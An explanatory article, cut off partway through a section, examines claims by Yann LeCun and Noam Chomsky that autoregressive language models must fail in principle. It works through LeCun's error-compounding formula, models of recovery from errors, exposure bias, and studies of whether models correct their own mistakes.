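# Claims that autoregressive language models must fail in principle, and how later models fared

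## What is an autoregressive language model, and what makes a limit one of principle?

An autoregressive language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities that depend on everything before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models, which have improved quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some scientists nevertheless think these models will always have certain failings, no matter how large they are or how long they are trained. This claim about a limit in principle is much stronger than the complaint that a particular model does something badly, which the next model may fix.

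Well-known claims of this sort come from the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the linguist Noam Chomsky. In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that when someone pushes a table, an object resting on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this, and concluded that a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), published in the New York Times on 8 March 2023, attributes "ineradicable defects" to these programs. It says that they learn real languages no more easily than languages no human child could acquire, and that, because they cannot explain English syntax, they may well misread a sentence such as "John is too stubborn to talk to". Later that month, in a debate at New York University, LeCun added that if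 every token (piece of text) has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard, repeats the formula and calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

### How the model writes

Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Many developers build their list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, a procedure that merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol and then repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, so ab becomes d and the string becomes dcddc. Then dc becomes e, which leaves ede. This shortens the string from eight symbols to three but expands the vocabulary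 from three symbols to five. The same procedure applied to English text from the internet yields a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

The model's task is to assign probabilities to texts. For a text of n tokens, the probability of the whole equals the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

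$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for any distribution over texts. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the exact conditional probabilities are intractable to compute, so an autoregressive model approximates them with learned ones.

So writing from left to right does not by itself rule out any pattern of text. Even a distribution that gave all its weight to correct proofs could be written as a product of next-token probabilities. But computing those probabilities may be very hard. To give the right probability to "yes" as the first word of an answer, a model may have to solve the entire problem before it writes anything. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is not the only way to split up a text. Diffusion language models, which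 Baptista and colleagues describe as an emerging alternative, work on a whole passage at once.

One example prompt, from the *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), is "The capital of Germany is". In this illustration, with invented numbers, the network gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.90, "a" 0.05 and "Bonn" 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.03 over all other tokens. The program draws one token at random in those proportions. If it draws "Berlin", it adds that token to the text and runs the same network on the longer text. If a full stop then gets a probability of 0.70, the continuation "Berlin." has a probability of 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63.

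Drawing tokens in this way is called sampling. About one run in fifty will produce "Bonn", and the network must then continue from a text that contains "Bonn". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would never write "Bonn" here. Drawing "a" is not a mistake, because the sentence can continue "a city of more than three million people". LeCun does not dispute this account. He describes the same loop in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), where the system picks a token from the distribution, shifts it into the input and predicts again.

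### How the model learns

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer takes a very large corpus of existing text (Baptista and colleagues give about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3) and adjusts the network step by step to give higher probability to the token that comes next. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) points out that the preceding text at this stage always comes from the corpus, never from the model. Once the model is in use, the tokens it generates are added to the context.

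Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers first used this method largely to fit answers to human preferences, and later also applied it to problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model learns from text it has written itself, and training rewards it for scoring well, which may differ from resembling human text.

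A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Each extra token requires another run of the network, with all the earlier tokens as input, so a longer chain of thought gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep interim results. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The first reasoning models reached the public in the second half of 2024, after LeCun and Chomsky had made the claims above. They still write one token at a time and are fully autoregressive.

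### Network, training and system

An in-principle claim holds something fixed and lets the rest vary. In an October 2023 post, LeCun (2023) wrote that the poor reasoning and planning of autoregressive models would "not be fixed by making them bigger and training them on more data". This claim lets model size and the quantity of data vary, but LeCun did not say in the post whether a different training method, or a program that checks the model's output, would help. What a claim excludes depends on what it holds fixed, and it could hold at least three different things fixed.

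One kind of limit comes from the architecture, which determines what the network can compute even with the best possible setting of its internal numbers. Almost all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) worked out exactly which artificial languages an idealised transformer can recognise if it stores its numbers with fixed precision. They then trained real transformers, an experiment that could have contradicted the theory's prediction. The networks generalised perfectly to strings of new lengths in the languages that the idealised transformer can recognise, and consistently failed to do so in the languages that it cannot.

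Apart from the error formula, LeCun's Harvard slides claim that an autoregressive model performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output. How much this restricts a model depends on whether it must answer immediately or can write a chain of thought first. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites an argument by the computer scientist Eran Malach that much of the power of autoregressive models comes from the chain of thought rather than the particular network.

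A limit can also lie in what a network learns from given data with a given objective. A good setting of the network may exist that no training procedure ever finds. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple artificial language, in which each text is one randomly chosen symbol repeated to the end. A transformer can provably represent this language for a vocabulary of any size. Yet when the researchers trained a model with 106 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on 41 million tokens of it, learning became harder as they raised the number of symbols from 1,024 to 131,072. Someone who saw only these failures might have wrongly concluded that the architecture was too weak.

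LeCun's table example is a claim about training data, because the missing fact is supposed to be absent from text. The error argument is harder to classify. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a comment that attributes the problem to training by pure imitation. According to the comment, a model trained on many examples of its own mistakes, each followed by a correction, would stay coherent for a long time while still generating one token at a time.

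A claimed limit may also apply to the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, its sampling method and whatever checks its work. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, asks which system LeCun's formula is supposed to describe. A model that writes a long proof without feedback has no way of learning that a step was invalid. If the model is coupled to a verifier, such as the checker of the formal proof language Lean, the verifier can reject the step and the model can try again. Miranda leaves it to experiment whether the formula fits the coupled system. LeCun's target may have been narrower from the start. An attendee's notes on a May 2023 talk, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), include the qualification that a planner or a chain of thought on top of the model could solve the problem, though it is unclear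 whether the qualification is LeCun's or the note-taker's.

A success by one kind of system may not refute a claim about another kind. A model with a calculator can multiply twenty-digit numbers, which refutes the claim that the combination cannot, but is no evidence that the network alone can. A model trained on video as well as text may correctly predict that the object moves with the table, but this does not refute LeCun's claim about text-only models. If a text-only model without tools reliably gets the table question right, the network can evidently compute the answer and training on text can evidently produce such a network, so a claim that either is impossible is false. If the same model got the question wrong, this would not prove either impossible, because another round of training might have gone better.

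### What would refute such a claim

One clear counterexample refutes the claim that "no model of this kind will ever do X", but no number of failures can confirm it, because the claim also covers models that nobody has built yet. Whether failures even make it more believable depends on why the models failed. For example, one participant in the discussion under the *Contra LeCun* post asked a small version of ChatGPT where a white rook stood on a chessboard. With one description of the row, the model was wrong nine times out of ten. It was right six times out of ten after a slight rewording that replaced the digit 3 with "three" and removed the names of the empty squares. This is an anecdote with a tiny sample, but the first result alone would have looked like an inability to keep track of a board.

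A mathematical proof can avoid this problem by showing that no member of a precisely defined class will ever do X. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines theorems with experiments to identify where further scaling "cannot progress". Even with a theorem, it remains an open question whether the systems people use belong to the class it covers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes relating formal results to the behaviour of real trained models as a central challenge for the field, which suggests that the connection is often missing.

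An experiment can test a claim only if the claim specifies an outcome. In the 2024 podcast, LeCun lists understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning, and says that language models can do none of these "or they can only do them in a very primitive way". The last clause makes it hard to think of a success that would count against him, since any success can be called primitive. Claims about trends have a similar weakness. The claim that success falls towards zero as texts get longer is compatible with success at any length tried so far, unless it specifies a rate. By contrast, *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) ranks tasks by how much usable information they offer a learner, predicts that performance on higher-ranked tasks will improve more predictably with scale, and says that a systematic violation of this order would be evidence against its theory.

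The evidence against a claimed limit can be a comparison rather than a task that a model completes. Chomsky and colleagues hold that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", so a reliable difference in ease of learning would count against their claim.

A testable claim also has to specify the kind of system and include some way to tell real success from an imitation of it. The simplest imitation is luck. Guessing by coin flip gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, but it gets ten in a row right only about once in a thousand attempts, so a test with enough independent questions makes luck an unlikely explanation.

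Contamination, the presence of a test question or its answer in the training data, is more troublesome because a model can then give the right response without being able to work it out. It inflates successes but does not explain failures, so it especially complicates testing claims that a single success would refute. The problem is worst for famous examples. "John is too stubborn to talk to" was a stock sentence in linguistics decades before ChatGPT, and since March 2023 a widely copied newspaper essay has included it alongside the correct reading. A later model's correct interpretation of that sentence is therefore weak evidence of ability. To reduce the risk, researchers write new sentences with the same structure after the model's training data ends, change the names and objects in a known problem, or generate artificial languages at random. With the leading commercial models, they mostly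 cannot search the training data to see whether something very similar was already there.

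## Does LeCun's error-compounding argument go through?

On 24 March 2023, LeCun argued the "yes" side in a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, titled *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* He made the error argument in his opening statement and soon afterwards posted it on Twitter with a link to his slides. A Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "Autoregressive LLMs always err"), preserves the posts. He wrote that training can reduce e, the chance that a token leaves the "tree" of correct answers, but that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He added that reinforcement learning from human feedback may also reduce e, but that the exponential divergence would remain. He said a real solution would have to make the models non-autoregressive and keep their fluency.

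The tree is a picture of all the texts a model could write. Each token is a fork, and each complete text is a path from the root to a tip. Some of the paths are correct answers, and these form a smaller tree inside the large one. To finish with a correct answer, the model has to stay inside the smaller tree at every fork. If it does so with probability 1 − e at the first token, and with the same probability at every later token, then the chance of staying inside for n tokens is

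$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

LeCun has changed the argument very little since. The slides of his Harvard lecture (LeCun, 2024) give the formula without any condition. The slides of his September 2025 seminar at New York University (LeCun, 2025) add the words "assuming independence of errors" but keep the same verdict. According to the trade publication PPC Land, he ended that seminar by advising people interested in human-level AI not to work on language models.

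The formula follows from its assumptions, but it is doubtful that those assumptions describe language models. If a model can repair its errors, the conclusion fails even if the rest of the argument is right.

### What the numbers imply

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens, the probability is about one in 23,000. Miranda expresses this decay as a half-life of roughly (log 2)/e tokens, where e is the error rate per token. The chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at e = 1% and every 700 at e = 0.1%.

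A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* complains that halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", only doubles the length of the model's coherent texts. The arithmetic is right, since 0.99^100 and 0.995^200 are both about 37%.

Whether a doubling is a small gain depends on how hard it is to halve e, which the formula doesn't specify. To get a 1,000-token answer right nine times out of ten, a model needs an error rate of about one in 9,500. For 100,000 tokens, it needs about one in 950,000. These rates are demanding, but nothing in the argument shows that training can't reach them. LeCun's conclusion relies on the fact that, for any fixed e above zero, the probability of success tends to zero as the answer gets longer. But a given report or proof has a definite length, and for any fixed length the probability of success tends to one as e gets smaller.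 To derive a ceiling on useful length, LeCun would need to show that training cannot push e below some value above zero, and he doesn't argue for this in his posts.

Even if every premise is true, the formula predicts only how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, which later researchers could compare with measured results. It does not identify any task that autoregressive models will never do.

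### Is the error rate constant, and are errors independent?

Miranda lists the formula's assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors at different positions are independent, and errors are never corrected.

A small change to the first assumption has a large effect. Suppose that e starts at 1% for the first token and then falls, so that at token i it is 1/(99 + i). The chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without an error is then 9%, compared with 0.004% for a constant 1%. If e starts at 1% but falls faster, as 1/(9 + i)², the chance of an error-free text never drops below 90%. With the slower fall, the sum of the error rates over all positions grows without limit, so the chance of success still goes to zero, though slowly. With the faster one, the sum stays finite. A critic of LeCun therefore has to show that e falls fast enough to keep this sum finite, not just that it falls towards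 zero as context accumulates.

As a text gets longer, e could fall or rise. Once a proof has fixed its notation and strategy, fewer continuations are plausible and the next symbol is easier to get right. But a longer text also gives the model more to keep track of. A participant in the *Contra LeCun* discussion played a game of chess with GPT-4, which made decent legal moves for much longer than GPT-3.5 had. About 30 moves in, by the participant's count, it lost track of its king and rooks, and the next three moves it suggested were all illegal. One game proves little, but this one is consistent with an error rate that is smaller rather than vanishing.

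Independence is less important than the discussion around it would suggest. Let e_i be the probability that the model leaves the tree at token i, given that it has not left before. The probability of never leaving is then exactly

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

whether or not errors are independent. If each e_i stays above some fixed positive number, the product shrinks exponentially. A defender of LeCun could drop independence altogether and keep the conclusion, provided that those conditional error rates do stay up.

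Independence matters when an average error rate is used to predict success on long texts. If a model never errs on half of all prompts and errs on 2% of tokens on the other half, its average error rate is 1%, and the formula gives a success rate of 0.004% at 1,000 tokens. The true rate is about 50%, because all the errors fall on the same half of the prompts. Errors concentrated in this way always leave more answers error-free than the same number of errors spread evenly.

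On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, LeCun acknowledged that independence is "a very strong assumption" but still drew the exponential conclusion from it. Fridman asked whether there might be a "gravitational pull towards the truth", since true statements are presumably well represented in the training data. LeCun said no, and gave a different kind of reason. He said developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but training covers only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and the model will produce nonsense on the rest. He added that a random string of characters in the prompt can throw a model off, and so can translating a few words of an English question into another language.

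This is a serious worry, but it is about strange prompts, whereas the formula is about long answers. A ten-token answer to a strange prompt may be nonsense while a thousand-token answer to a familiar one is fine. If failures cluster on unfamiliar prompts, then errors are strongly correlated, which is when the formula is most misleading. LeCun's answer to Fridman is better read as a new argument than as a defence of the old one, and he seems to rely more on the new argument now. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, James Manyika of Google asked him about the limitations of language models. LeCun named three, none of them compounding errors: the models try to predict details of the world that nobody can predict, they lack a world model to plan with, and there is always a long tail of questions nobody has trained them for.

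### What if the model can recover?

Suppose a model working through a problem writes that 7 × 8 is 54, corrects this to 56 two lines later, and reaches the right answer. Did it leave the tree of correct answers when it wrote 54?

Whether a model can recover from an error depends on what counts as a correct answer. If a correct answer must contain no false statements, errors are irreversible by definition, because the model cannot delete what it has written. But then (1 − e)^n is only the probability of a flawless text, and a person who wants the solution to a problem does not usually need the working to be flawless.

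If instead a correct answer is one that ends in the right result, the model did not leave the tree, since it could still reach that result. The formula is now about something people care about, but e has become the probability of a mistake from which no continuation could recover. As long as the model has room to write more, some continuation nearly always could, because the model can write that the previous line was wrong and start again. The value of e might therefore be thousands of times smaller than the rate of visible slips. LeCun's argument is persuasive only if we estimate e from visible slips, which are common, and treat each one as impossible to recover from.

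The bluntest reply in the *Contra LeCun* discussion makes a similar point. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) identifies the reply's writer as Gwern, who says LeCun is "trivially wrong" because inner monologue (an early name for chain of thought) works. During a monologue a model can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the probability of error can rise and then fall and does not simply grow with length. LeCun's defender in that exchange accepted this for factual errors. Gwern's logic is right for the probability that the final answer is wrong, but the probability that a text contains no error anywhere can only fall as the text gets longer, as LeCun described.

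A simple model shows how much recovery changes. At each token the model is either on a path that leads to a correct result or off it. If it is on the path, it leaves with probability e. If it is off the path, it returns with probability r. Let p_n be the probability that it is on the path after n tokens, with a start on the path. Then

$$p_{n+1}=p_n(1-e)+(1-p_n)\,r$$

As n grows, p_n settles at the value for which departures and returns balance:

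$$p_\infty=\frac{r}{e+r}$$

If r = 0, the model never returns to the path, and p_n equals (1 − e)^n, which is LeCun's formula. If e = 0.01 and r = 0.05, an average departure from the path lasts 20 tokens, and in the long run the model is on the path 0.05/0.06, or 83%, of the time.

| Tokens written | No error anywhere (e = 0.01) | On the path at the end (e = 0.01, r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
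| 100 | 37% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 83% |

Slips are equally frequent in both columns. The two quantities are nearly equal at ten tokens but differ by a factor of about 20,000 at a thousand.

The value of r in this example is invented. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, a January 2025 blog post by Sawtell-Rickson, reports a small test on one of Meta's Llama 3 models. Given the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple", the model retracted the claim and named Facebook, though on other attempts it continued with the falsehood. This shows that r is not always zero, but how often models catch errors they made themselves still needs proper measurement. The value of r also need not be constant. A model that has built ten further steps on a false one may be less likely to recover than a model that has just slipped, and if r shrinks quickly enough as the model stays off the path, long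 texts will fail after all. Miranda proposes to settle the question by fitting both the geometric formula and a two-state model of this kind to data on success at different lengths, but reports no results.

Some errors cannot be undone. A program that controls a computer may delete a file that has no backup or send an email to the wrong person. Suppose that errors occur at 1% of tokens and that one error in a hundred is irreversible. The rate of irreversible errors is then one in 10,000 tokens, and the chance of having avoided one halves about every 6,900 tokens. The decline is still exponential, but much slower than if every error were final. This is the strongest version of LeCun's argument that allows for recovery from other errors. It applies more to actions in the world than to answers in a chat window, and its force depends on the rate of irreversible errors, which cannot be inferred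 from the rate of ordinary ones.

The formula would also apply to human authors. A careful author who makes one slip per thousand words would have a chance of about one in 10^43 of writing a 100,000-word book with no mistakes. This is true in the strict sense, since nearly every long book contains a mistake. Yet we do not conclude that human authors are doomed, because they reread and correct their work, and because most of their mistakes do not spoil the book.

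The error-compounding argument also applies to the kind of system LeCun prefers. He wants machines to plan with a world model, a network that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. On his slides from January 2024, LeCun applies the same world model at one time step after another. Sawtell-Rickson points out that a world model makes errors too, and that these will accumulate over the steps. LeCun could answer that he wants several levels of planning. To get from his office to Paris, the system would first plan to reach the airport, and only then plan to go down to the street for a taxi. The top-level plan has fewer steps, so there are fewer chances for error. But a language model can also write an outline before the details. The more important difference is that LeCun's planner would revise its whole plan before acting on any of it. If revision is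 what protects the planner from exponentially compounding errors, then the argument against language models depends on whether they revise, and we can't tell that from the fact that they write one token at a time.

### Learning by imitation

LeCun's defender on the *Contra LeCun* page relies on a stronger version of the argument, which gives a reason why one error should lead to more. A model pretrained on human text treats its own output as though a person had written it. If it wrongly writes that a queen has been captured, a mistake not found in chess books, it bases its later predictions on that capture, and each further error takes it further from anything it saw in training. Arbuzov and colleagues trace the formal treatment of this problem, which researchers call exposure bias, to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues.

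The theory behind it comes from robotics. In behaviour cloning, a learner watches an expert and trains to choose the action that the expert would choose in each situation. For a language model, the experts are human writers, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Suppose that the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in situations of the kind that the expert gets into. A mistake at step t may put it in a situation that the expert never met, where it has learned nothing useful, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong as well. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong actions is then at most

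$$\varepsilon T+\varepsilon(T-1)+\cdots+\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With ε = 0.001 this comes to about 5 wrong actions in 100 steps and about 20 in 200 steps, so doubling the length quadruples the number of wrong actions. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the errors from cloning can grow with the square of the length. Their result does not assume that errors are independent, but it describes the worst case, and a learner that recovers from its mistakes does better.

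In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner acts, and the expert then labels the situations the learner reached with the action it should have taken. These examples go into the training set, and the cycle repeats. If an expert could take over after any single wrong action and limit the damage, the learner's total error then grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square.

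LeCun's defender knew of DAgger but thought it hopeless for language, because people would have to take "all physics books ever written", insert the model's mistakes and write out the corrections, and the resulting dataset would need to be many times larger than the internet. *Contra LeCun* replies that the model needs examples only of small deviations, since it can stop a mistake as it starts. The post concedes that even this set looks immense, but suggests that imitation may sometimes yield much more than a list of the expert's moves. In its extreme example, the expert's actions build a working copy of the expert, so a learner who imitates them once acquires all of the expert's skill. Human language might contain the patterns of human thought in some similar way, though this is speculative, as the post acknowledges.

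In reinforcement learning, the model produces the unfamiliar situations itself and a score replaces the expert's correction, so developers did not need anyone to annotate all of physics. This is weaker than DAgger in one respect, because a score does not specify what the model should have written. But a model that learns from its own attempts is no longer only imitating, and training can reward it for recovering from errors. LeCun remarked that human feedback may reduce e without removing the divergence, but he did not consider r. If training also increases r, the long-run result changes.

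Even pure imitation need not fail on long tasks. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which developers also use in pretraining. They proved that the number of demonstrations a learner needs can be independent of the length of the task. The result requires that, as tasks get longer, the total reward stays within a fixed range and the learner's set of candidate policies does not become more complex. The second condition is natural for a network that uses the same parameters at every step.

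Length can drop out because a longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, so the error rate per decision falls as the demonstrations get longer. In LeCun's notation, e behaves like c/n for some constant c, and (1 − c/n)^n does not go to zero as n grows. With c = 0.1, it is about 90% at both 100 and 10,000 steps.

The theorem rules out the general claim that a learner trained only by imitation must compound its errors, and an in-principle argument needs that claim. It does not guarantee that language models will write long texts well. It assumes that some setting of the learner reproduces the expert, and it compares performance on tasks as long as the demonstrations, so it does not cover a model that runs for far longer than any text in its training data.

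### Does improbable mean wrong?

When Gwern's objection had disposed of the simple claim about errors, LeCun's defender in the *Contra LeCun* discussion offered a mathematical argument that does not mention errors at all. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the distribution of the model's text, and treat both as processes in which each token depends only on the one before. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability under p of roughly exp(−nH(p)), where H(p) is the entropy of human text, or how surprising the next token is on average. A typical text by the model has a probability under p of roughly exp(−n(D(q‖p) + H(q))), where D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q departs from p. The model's text is therefore less probable than human text by a factor of exp(−nτ), with

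$$\tau=D(q\,\|\,p)+H(q)-H(p)$$

If τ is positive, the gap grows exponentially. The commenter argues that τ must be positive because a model with a limited context is less certain of the next token than a perfect model would be, so H(q) must exceed H(p).

That step fails for many real systems. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a model of it always outputs heads. The model has zero entropy, and τ is about −0.22. Its output, an unbroken run of heads, is more probable under the true distribution than a typical sequence of real tosses. Language models behave somewhat like this whenever the decoding method favours likely tokens over unlikely ones, as greedy decoding does. Their text may then be more probable than human text, but that is not a sign of quality.

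Even if τ is positive, the text need not be bad. Suppose human writers choose "but" in 80% of cases and "however" in 20%, while a model uses each half the time. After 100 such choices, a typical text by the model is about 10^18 times less probable under the human distribution than a typical human text, yet it may contain no mistakes. By the same calculation, any writer with a distinctive style drifts exponentially far from the average writer. The original post's author made this objection in a reply. He argued that what matters is whether each step makes sense given the steps before it, and that someone who learns from another person's writing should not aim to produce the same texts.

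The argument's remaining observation is that a long text written by a model soon becomes a context unlike those in its training data. The commenter thinks we should not expect good predictions in such contexts without examples. That is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on how well networks generalise to unfamiliar contexts, and we cannot determine that by calculating joint probabilities.

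### Two error rates instead of one

Arbuzov and colleagues try to replace LeCun's formula with a better one. They divide the tokens of a text into k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others that grammar and the surrounding words largely determine. Each group has its own error rate:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They expect e_non, the error rate on non-key tokens, to approach zero as context accumulates, so that reliability depends on the key tokens. If the number of key tokens, k, grows like the logarithm of the output length n, the probability of success falls only as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, it falls faster, but still more slowly than exponentially. If k stops growing, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions, the risk of failure stops growing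 too.

Some tokens surely matter more than others, but the evidence that k grows slowly is thin. The main figure the paper cites comes from a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If k is always 9% of n, the decay is still exponential. With e_key at 5% and no other errors, success would be about 1% at 1,000 tokens and effectively zero at 10,000. It would be about 20% and 0.6% if k were the square root of n, and 36% at both lengths if k were capped at 20. The paper states that this slower growth is a hypothesis. Dependence on distant context is also not the same as importance, because a digit in a calculation may depend only on the line above it and still ruin the result if it is wrong.

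The paper also cites a system that compressed 99% of its context and lost less than 1.5% in accuracy, and concludes that the number of key tokens must have a limit. But that result concerns how much of a given text a model needs to read, which is separate from how many chances it has to go wrong when it writes.

Its use of majority voting is no more convincing. When a program samples many solutions to each problem and takes the most common answer, scores on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K rise by 17.9 percentage points. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, uniformly compounding errors could not produce such a gain. In fact they could. If each solution is correct with probability 37%, exactly as LeCun's formula gives for 100 tokens at e = 1%, and the wrong solutions scatter over many different answers, then the correct answer will usually be the most common. The formula could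 be true of every single run while the system as a whole is reliable. (Voting does not help when the model lacks a fact and every sample fails in the same way, as the paper acknowledges.)

Arbuzov and colleagues call their proposal "a synthesis, not a derivation", and note that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark. They base their decay curves on other people's findings and have not fitted them to data. The paper shows that the same average error rate is compatible with very different curves, but it does not establish which of them real models follow.

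## Do models recover from their own mistakes?

The accuracy of long outputs depends largely on r, the rate at which a model recovers from its errors. In 2022 and 2023, around the time he made the argument, most experiments suggested that r was low. It seems to be higher in reasoning models, but they still miss many mistakes, and they do much worse when the mistake is an action.

### Before reasoning models

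Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured how errors build up when a model continues its own text. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each one to a length of at most 512 tokens. Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so they used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia to approximate them. The error at each position was the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities for the next token. An error in this sense need not be a false statement or even a bad sentence.

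The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with the length of the text. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 accumulated 61% more error than it would have if its own earlier output had not made its later predictions worse. With a sampling method that chose unlikely tokens more often, the excess was 25%. The greedy texts tended to loop, and one kept repeating that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December.

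So the effect is real but was modest at these lengths. The measured total error was about 1.6 times the baseline, while the worst case allowed by imitation-learning theory would have been hundreds of times the baseline. Arora and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper by Tianxing He and colleagues, which found that language models can recover from a bad context by themselves.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before any working. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the claim that 13 × 745 = 9677, when the product is 9685. When the researchers asked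 in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. When asked separately about the false claims they had made in defence of wrong answers, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

All the questions of one kind had the same correct answer, so a habit of starting with the wrong word was enough to push the models' accuracy on the original questions below chance, to 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4. The rejection rates are more informative because they show that the models wrote claims they could recognize as false. They did so because the text already contained a wrong answer that the claims would support. LeCun's defender in the *Contra LeCun* discussion had described the same mechanism.

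Many of the errors came from requiring an immediate answer. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models made no errors on the senator questions and erred on at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed false claim about 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples that give a wrong solution, admit the mistake and then give the right solution.

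In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, without any hint about whether the first answer was right. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 lost half its score on a set of common-sense questions in one round. Scores rose only when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

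These drops do not show that the models never repaired anything. Suppose that a model is right with probability a, that a review spoils a right answer with probability b and that it repairs a wrong one with probability c. The accuracy after the review is

$$a(1-b)+(1-a)\,c$$

which is an improvement only if c/b is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4, with a at 95.5%, the review would have to repair wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. A good model therefore needs very good judgement to gain anything from a second look. Huang and colleagues concluded that this judgement was what the models lacked.

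### Rewarding only the final answer

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that led a model to re-check its work without being given examples of re-checking. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) started from a pretrained model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem. A program checked the final results, and training made responses that scored above their group's average more likely. The only other reward was for putting the working and the answer between the right markers. Nobody supplied worked solutions or scored the individual steps, so the model lost no reward for a false step if it fixed the mistake before answering.

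DeepSeek-AI called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model reconsidered its work. In one example, an intermediate version is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "wait", goes back to the original equation and works through it again.

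If e were constant and errors were final, longer responses should have been right less often. Here length and accuracy rose together. This fits poorly with LeCun's formula, but it does not prove that the model was recovering from errors. Training may also have reduced e, and a longer solution may consist of smaller, easier steps. A model that writes "wait" more often does not necessarily correct itself more often either. To measure recovery, we need to know what happens after a mistake.

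### How often does a correction work?

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared small reasoning models with ordinary models, mostly from the same families. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the reasoning in each response and mark failures such as invalid inferences and factual errors. They then counted how often a response with at least one failure still ended in the right answer.

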